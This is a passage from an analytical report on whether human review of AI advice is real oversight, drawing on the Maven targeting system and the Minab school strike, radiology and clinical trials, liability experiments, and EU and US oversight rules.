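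The two descriptions of the software differ less than they seem to, because a database that combines many sources and ranks people can act as a recommendation if officers start from the top of the ranking. The main disagreement is about what officers did next, and only someone with access to military records could settle it. Outsiders cannot check the statements of either the six officers or the military.

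A 20-second review would not by itself prove that officers were careless. Radiologists in the German screening programme typically spent even less time on examinations tagged "normal", but they were looking at the images themselves. An officer who checks only whether a target is a man cannot tell whether that man belongs to an armed group.

The short reviews also seem to have been avoidable. One person could review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each in about 26 eight-hour days. A team of 30 could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same time. This calculation leaves out the urgency of a strike on someone who may soon move, but reviewers can check most of the evidence about who a person is before a strike becomes urgent.

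### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Besides detecting objects and matching them with weapons, as described earlier, Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

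According to press reports, the number of targets the military can process with Maven has risen from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. Processing a target does not mean striking it, and it is unclear from the reports how much checking is included. At 5,000 a day, staff would finish one target about every 17 seconds around the clock. If each target needed half an hour of a person's attention, the work would require more than 300 people a day, each working an eight-hour shift.

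American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times (2026). In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said Maven had cut the time for much of that work to several minutes.

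Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. Targeting has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that the Maven software now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Reviewers can therefore reject a target, but much of what they know about it reaches them through the software.

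Faster preparation could give these reviewers more time for each target if commanders kept the deadline and the number of targets the same. In February, commanders had to prepare a very large opening attack at short notice. Albergotti writes that the more immediate worry is whether human reviewers can keep up, or will approve targets without enough time to check for civilians.

### The school in Minab

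On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

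The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Albergotti adds that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

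The American targeting data still described the site as a military facility. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings the New York Times reported in March. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data, and officers had apparently not checked it properly against newer images.

Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven with its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

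The error was in the data before Maven processed it, and the dispute is about why nobody caught it. None of these accounts gives evidence that an AI model misidentified the school as a barracks in an image.

### Ignored warnings or missing ones?

Unnamed sources have given two explanations. According to The New Arab, three of them told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

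By contrast, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why the staff expected this.

CNN's sources describe under-reliance, in which people rejected good advice to check again, while Bloomberg's describe an error of omission, in which people counted on a warning that never came. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and staff expected them in another, or if different people made different mistakes. The remedies would differ, because adding more alerts to Maven would help people who were waiting for one but might do little for people who were already dismissing alerts because they had no time to act on them.

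Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that staff often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has added a feature since the strike that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

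The Pentagon had also cut staff who might have caught the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not included the units in the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

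It is uncertain whether the full team would have caught the mistake. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets equally over one eight-hour day would have had just under five minutes for each target, and one person would have had 29 seconds. Planners had longer than a day, and a team could have concentrated on sites near homes and schools. But to find this error, they would have had to look at recent images of a place that their own database listed as a military base.

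### Can human error be separated from the AI?

In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI. Central Command had probably chosen the compound in advance from a list that analysts had built over decades. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the changes.

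The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg, in September, listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and staff cuts. The claim that people made the original error could still be true. Analysts may have left the wrong label in the database, and other people may then have failed to check it because they trusted Maven to do so.

Natali Gbele, a researcher in international law, doubts that the two kinds of failure can be separated. She argues in Völkerrechtsblog that software which filters and presents intelligence influences the final decision even if a person makes it, and can quickly spread an old error through the whole process. She wrote in April, before officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site had gone through Maven, so she could only treat the software's role in the strike as a possibility.

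Her argument describes well how such decisions are made, but it does not show that the school would have survived without Maven. The wrong label was in the database before the software used it, and planners working by hand from the same data could have made the same mistake. They would probably have prepared fewer targets in the time available, though, which could have kept the school off the first day's list or left more time to check it. The Vincennes case has a similar difficulty. People made the fatal errors there too, but they were using displays that hid the altitude and a console that made another aircraft's signal look like the airliner's.

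### What is known and what the Pentagon has published

The claims about Minab have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The site was visibly a school years before the strike | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can check |
| American missiles hit it | United Nations investigators and unnamed US officials; the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
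| Outdated data labelled it as a military site | Unnamed officials, in reports by several news organisations |
| Staff ignored warnings to re-verify old data | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's findings are not binding. President Trump had said in July he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

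The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed reviewing the intelligence behind the strike.

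By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that top officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, but had not set a date. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release.

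## When is the freedom to refuse AI advice real?

The freedom to refuse AI advice is real only when a person has effective discretion, meaning that she can recognise wrong advice and reject it for a reason. Without effective discretion, she may still have good reasons to accept the advice, but her approval is not a check on whether the advice is right in the case in front of her.

### The argument that fast approval is not a choice

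The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. The reasoning behind this criticism has four steps:

1. A person has a real choice to reject advice only if she can detect that it is wrong.
2. Detecting that advice is wrong takes some minimum amount of time and information.
3. Some workflows give people less than this minimum.
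4. In those workflows, approving advice is not an exercise of judgment.

A person should count as able to detect errors if she rejects wrong advice more often than right advice because of something she noticed about the case. Requiring certainty would be unfair, because few doctors or officers could meet that standard. Someone who rejects one recommendation in ten at random is using her retained autonomy, but she has no effective discretion. This test makes discretion a matter of degree, so people can agree on the facts of a workflow and still disagree about whether the choice was real.

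The minimum time depends on what the person has to find out. An officer can see in seconds that a set of coordinates lies in the sea, but may need hours to establish whether a particular man belongs to an armed group. War on the Rocks gives a harder example, in which analysts have found an enemy commander in a crowded district and a strike would be lawful. But he is taking part in secret ceasefire talks, his compound is next to an important cultural site, and he is about to leave. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether the military could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser says whether it should. An officer who has time only to confirm the commander's identity has not considered whether the military should strike.

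Extra time does not help someone who lacks the right information. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that operators struggle to spot unreliable outputs when they cannot see how a system produced them, especially at speed and scale.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Simple arithmetic shows whether a workflow could give people enough time:

time per recommendation = number of reviewers × length of shift / number of recommendations

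Suppose software produces 5,000 recommendations a day, roughly the number of targets the US military can reportedly process with Maven, and each needs five minutes of a person's attention. Reviewing them all would take 25,000 minutes a day, which would require 35 people working 12-hour shifts.

| Reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Time for each of 5,000 recommendations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
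| 35 | 5 minutes 2 seconds |

These figures assume that nobody takes a break. If reviewers spend a quarter of each shift on meals, rest and briefings, the work needs 47 of them. Recommendations may also arrive in bursts. If half of them came within two hours, even with all 35 reviewers on duty, they would have about 100 seconds for each.

War on the Rocks also gets 86 seconds per decision, but by dividing 24 hours by the thousand strikes that opened the war with Iran. One person would have had that long for each strike if they had approved them all in turn without a break. Several people working in parallel would have had longer, and neither calculation shows how long anyone spent on a decision.

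Ukraine's experience suggests that a large volume of AI-identified targets does not by itself rule out careful review. Its Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, and people validate the targets before anyone fires. That is about 1,700 a day, which 12 reviewers, a small number for a country at war, could check at five minutes each on 12-hour shifts. *Human vs Machine* raises the concern that exhausted analysts will end up approving targets without properly checking them. Whether they do depends partly on how many analysts the army assigns.

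The five minutes is an assumption. If 30 seconds were enough for 4,000 easy cases, ten reviewers would have more than five minutes for each of the other 1,000. But they would need to know which cases were easy. The school in Minab was listed in the targeting database as a military site, so a reviewer who trusted the entry could well have classed it as easy.

### Experts who see the answer at once

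One objection is that experts may need hardly any time to make a judgment. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at the scene. The commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of an action that usually worked and imagined carrying it out. They looked for another only if they foresaw a problem. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's alert in two seconds because she has seen the same harmless shadow hundreds of times has used her judgment too.

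Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, wrote a paper with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people can trust a fast judgment only if the situation contains regular cues to the right answer and the person has learned those cues through long practice with good feedback. They also warned that feeling confident is no evidence that either condition holds.

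Screening radiologists meet these conditions fairly well, but officers who review targets often do not, because they get much less feedback and their enemy tries to fool them.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can have real expertise in one part of their job and none in another. An imagery analyst may recognise a rocket launcher at a glance, but she would still have to look up a database entry's date to learn that it is ten years out of date. So expertise shortens the minimum time for some checks but not others.

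### Deferring for good reasons

People can also reasonably choose to let a more reliable source settle the matter. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a version of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate for someone if she would act better, by the reasons that already apply to her, by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. She should then let the directive replace her own weighing, because treating it as one more reason to weigh would reintroduce her own mistakes.

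Raz's reasoning about people and institutions also applies to AI advice. In the earlier example, a person who is right 80% of the time and knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time should follow the AI whenever they disagree. In doing so, she exercises judgment about the adviser, though not about the case. The conclusion that fast approval involves no judgment is therefore too strong.

Deferring in this way is justified only if she has good evidence that the AI is more reliable than she is on this kind of case, in the conditions where she is using it. Raz also thought that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would say this about the decision to kill someone, though others would rather have fewer mistakes, whoever or whatever decides.

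A person who defers to advice can still reject some of it. Raz distinguished clear mistakes, which are easy to spot, from great ones, which are large. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers. If all but one are whole numbers and the total is whole, the total is clearly wrong, even if it is only slightly off. An error of several thousand may go unnoticed unless someone redoes the sum. Similarly, a reviewer with 86 seconds can catch a clear mistake, such as a target in the sea, but may miss a great one, such as a school that the database lists as a barracks.

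The best reply to Raz's point is that deferring may be wise but doesn't provide a second safeguard. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who catches half of its errors and adds none of her own lowers the error rate to 5%, while one who always defers leaves it at 10%. An organisation that tells the public that a person verifies each recommendation is claiming something like the lower rate, even if its reviewers sensibly defer every time.

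An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that people lose most of the time AI saves if they redo its work, and add little if they don't. This overlooks errors that people can spot much faster than they could redo the work, such as a mistaken dose warning. The article does accept that reviewers catch real errors in some workflows, including obvious ones that an AI is bad at recognising. It says organisations should be honest about which workflows those are.

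### Judgment exercised in advance

A person may also have made the important judgment earlier, when setting the rules. Suppose a commander decides that hitting a wrong target is ten times as bad as failing to hit a right one. A strike is then justified only if p, the chance that the target is right, is greater than 10 × (1 − p), so p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. The commander can spend a week choosing that threshold, which an officer can then apply in seconds.

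Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 about a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. People will have to do most of any careful judgment over such a weapon beforehand.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the best-known theory of this kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats had demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons for several years without agreeing on what it meant. The two philosophers arrived at two conditions for it by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of deciding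 and would change in response to good reasons.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If commanders want to spare schools, the system must behave differently when a building is a school. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

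Control in this sense does not require a person to approve each action, and such approval does not guarantee it. An air-defence system with well-tested limits could meet both conditions even if nobody approves each shot. A targeting process could fail both, even if an officer approves every strike, because it keeps listing a school as a barracks and the officer does not understand where the label came from.

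Judgment in advance can keep a fast system under human control, but only in situations that the rule-makers foresaw. A 91% threshold gives no protection if the software computes 95% from an old map. Judging in advance also changes who makes the decision. If the commander made the judgment when setting the threshold, the officer who applies it in seconds is carrying out the commander's decision, and her approval adds no independent judgment unless she has the time to notice when the rule does not fit and the authority to act on that.

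### Refusing by default

The remaining objection is that a person who is short of time can always say no. Ten reviewers who insist on spending five minutes on each recommendation could check 1,440 of the 5,000 in a day and leave the other 3,560 unapproved, so nobody would strike an unchecked target. Refusing whatever hasn't been checked is often a good rule for buildings, because they will still be there the next day.

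Relying on a safe default works less well when refusing the advice is itself dangerous. A doctor who ignores every stroke alert she has no time to examine will leave some patients untreated until it is too late to help them. The Patriot crew in 2003 thought a missile was about to hit them, so holding fire seemed dangerous too. In such cases no option is safe enough to serve as the default.

Blanket refusal also rejects both right and wrong advice, so it fails the test above. The reviewer has made a real decision about whether to rely on the system today, but not about any particular recommendation. That decision can still be valuable, because it gives commanders who want more approvals a reason to hire more reviewers. But the decision depends on commanders tolerating a team that leaves 71% of the recommendations unapproved.

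### What it costs to say no

Someone who knows that advice is wrong may still hesitate to reject it, partly because of the adviser's rank. In a 1966 experiment, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger who claimed to be a doctor phone 22 hospital nurses. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label gave 10 as the daily maximum. Twenty-one were ready to give it before the researchers stepped in.

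In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in which the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both samples are small and old, and the experiments differed in more than one way. But the results fit the idea that people find it easier to resist an instruction when they understand the subject and have someone to consult. Software has no rank of its own, but if a commander has told his unit to use it, an officer may feel that rejecting its advice means contradicting him.

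Quotas and paperwork can have the same effect without anyone giving an order. Suppose approving a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. For a reviewer with 86 seconds per recommendation, each rejection takes the time allotted to about seven recommendations. If her superiors also count how many she finishes, each rejection will hurt her record.

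Doctors also have to consider how a court would judge them. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had also missed the condition, and in others the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

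| Case | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

Mock jurors read different versions of a case in which a radiologist made the same mistake. They tended to be more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. They read short descriptions online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The differences between versions are more informative, and they suggest that a radiologist takes on extra legal risk whenever she overrides an alert.

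Agreeing with the AI doesn't necessarily make a doctor safer from liability. An earlier experiment with mock jurors, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found that accepting an AI's advice reduced a doctor's liability risk when the AI recommended standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected that advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

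Unequal blame can change a doctor's decisions even when she has plenty of time. Suppose that following wrong advice and rejecting right advice would harm a patient equally. The doctor should then reject the advice whenever q, the chance that it is wrong, is above 50%. But if she expects three times as much blame for rejecting right advice as for following wrong advice, and wants to protect herself, she will reject it only if q > 3 × (1 − q), which means q is above 75%. When q is between 50% and 75%, she knows enough to reject the advice but has a personal reason to follow it.

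### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complicated automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, while blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the early criticism fell on operators who had struggled to understand what an automated system was doing.

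Much the same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against automation complacency.

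Vasquez was supervising a machine that acted rather than one that advised her, but her case still shows why it matters whether an approval was a real choice. An organisation can put a person at the last step, give her too little time to do the job and then blame her when something goes wrong. Elish does not claim that operators are never at fault. The officer on the Vincennes who failed to look at his own readout could have checked it in a moment. Blame is harder to justify if nobody in the reviewer's position could have caught the error.

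### Do oversight rules give people real control?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The research he reviewed suggests that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can use the promise of human oversight to justify a faulty system and shift responsibility for its errors onto front-line staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system.

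Green wrote before most of the experiments described in this report, which give a less uniform picture than his. For example, radiologists in Milan resisted most of the wrong ratings they saw. His demand for evidence holds up better than a blanket claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because people with the same legal right to override an algorithm can differ greatly in their ability to use it.

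The European Union and the United States have both written human judgment into rules on AI, but for different systems.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems; the Act excludes AI used only for military purposes | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
| What people must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
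| Help against over-reliance | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily |
| Minimum time for a decision | None | None |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to the idea of effective discretion. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its doctors no time to check anything would struggle to argue that it had supported them. But the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough, and overseers who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm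 each match separately before anyone acts on it, but the second check helps only if the two don't both defer to the software.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

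The American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is in some ways more demanding. It calls for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the target, do not need this approval.

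However, the directive covers only weapon systems, so it applies to a missile that selects targets but apparently not to separate software that recommends targets to planners. The problem of rapid approval is most likely to arise with this kind of decision support. Officers who use it must still obey the law of war and, under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, exercise appropriate judgment and care. Neither the law nor the principles set out what a reviewer needs in order to exercise that judgment and care.

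The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. When Senator Elissa Slotkin used similar wording in a bill, a critic told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined term was a loophole that could make the law meaningless. The Pentagon has a reason for flexibility, since a crew facing a missile and a planner with a week to decide need different rules. But a flexible standard could still require commanders to say in advance how much review is appropriate for each kind of decision and record how much took place.

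In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement in January. Two months later Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", which suggests that the Pentagon still considered it to be in force. He wanted it to keep up with the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war with Iran, and the changes may not give people more time. A researcher quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise such directives without asking Congress.

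### What Congress heard in September

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) brought the question before members of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice named decision support systems and warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Military Times reported that witnesses, including Anna Mysyshyn, whose remark about the approval button appears earlier, said human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

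The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and Mysyshyn's own institute. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software. They could therefore show why a formal right to refuse is not enough, but they could not establish how much time American reviewers have or how many errors they catch.

Congress was already considering a change that would bring decision support under the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said conventional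 planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision.

The House narrowly passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Congress then adjourned at the end of September until after the November elections.

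## How can decisions improve while people keep the final say?

The evidence is strongest for sorting cases so that people spend their time where it matters most, because a breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women tested this approach. Warnings about particular recommendations helped physicians in one small trial, while asking people to answer before they see the advice has had mixed results. Limiting people's ability to override the AI can raise average accuracy, but it weakens the protection against rare failures.

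### A first answer before the advice

The mildest remedies change only how people receive the advice, leaving them free to accept or reject any of it. Some, called cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions.

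The best-known test with AI advice is Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

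| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but it did not make them significantly more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people who were forced to think chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think raised accuracy by 19 points. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five, though a small error in the averages would shift that threshold a lot.

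Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose software based on staff preference might pick the version with which staff are most likely to follow wrong advice.

Having doctors answer before they see an AI's advice protects their correct judgements less than one might expect. In the Milan mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists who judged first still gave up many correct judgements. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which tested 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate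 in validation. Half of the participants answered before seeing its advice.

The researchers made the AI worse as the experiment went on. It was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and wrong about all of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Those who answered before getting the AI's advice got only 52% of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65% for the others. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, but they abandoned correct ones after getting the advice.

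Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Only six mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The result for the last ten recordings is harder to interpret than the general decline, because those recordings came with pictures that didn't match the sound, which may have confused people.

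People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can end up agreeing with it more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who answered first converged strongly on the AI's view, while those who used it throughout agreed with it less and were no less accurate. But the first group had five specialists and the second had three specialists and three trainees, so the difference may be due to who was in each group.

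These results seem to conflict with the trauma experiment, in which clinicians mostly kept their first answers. But those clinicians had only seconds to reconsider, while people listening to heart sounds could replay them as often as they liked and had read that the AI was highly accurate.

The extra time needed to answer before seeing the AI's advice varies. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, 57 seconds longer than those who saw the AI's analysis first, though this difference could be due to chance. They also scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first adds little time for a radiologist who would read the image anyway, but an officer with 86 seconds per target would lose about a third of that time to even a 30-second wait.

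### Warnings about a particular recommendation

Doctors could check advice more selectively if they could see which recommendations were doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice appears but leaves all the options open. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

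The nudge had two parts. The first showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that they would not expect too much or too little of it. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy score and a green, amber or red traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

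If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, it raised scores in the other three by about 15 points. That would be a large effect, but the interval also includes a very small one. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show which one worked. The heart-sound experiment gives a reason to doubt the general accuracy figure, since people who had read such a figure still missed a complete failure.

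Besides encouraging care, the traffic light also supplied opinions from three other models. Those models may have found the inserted errors easy to spot because a researcher, rather than ChatGPT, had written them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake, other language models may make the same one and give it a green light. A physician would then trust the wrong answer more than if she had seen no light. A better test would use a model's natural mistakes and report how often the light was green when the advice was wrong.

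This looks like the most practical of the display changes under a deadline, because the other models can finish their ratings before the physician opens the case and a coloured light takes about a second to read. However, the trial did not compare physicians who had more time with those who had less, and a hurried physician might stop checking anything marked green.

Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed right advice or corrected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But they did better because they followed the AI more often, and they would have reached 75% by always following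 it.

### Teaching people where a system fails

People learn in general training that AI makes mistakes, and training on a particular system teaches them which mistakes to expect. For example, radiologists might learn that their software often misses tumours near the edge of the image. They could then check the edges carefully and spend less time elsewhere.

This works only if people can recognise the cases the lesson describes. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why earlier attempts to teach people the failure patterns of language models did not work. One likely reason is that people struggle to match a new question to a description of the kind of question the model gets wrong. The paper proposes testing whether people can predict the AI's errors, instead of measuring only their accuracy with its help.

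An invented example shows why people need to recognize the cases where an AI is weak. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, but in only 14 of the 20 that involve blurred images. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on any image would get 16 of those 20 right. If she trusts herself on blurred images and the AI on the rest, the total rises from 90 to 92. But if she also mistakes 20 clear images for blurred ones, she will get 16 of them right where the AI would have got 19. The total then falls to 89, so she would have done better without the lesson, following the AI on every case.

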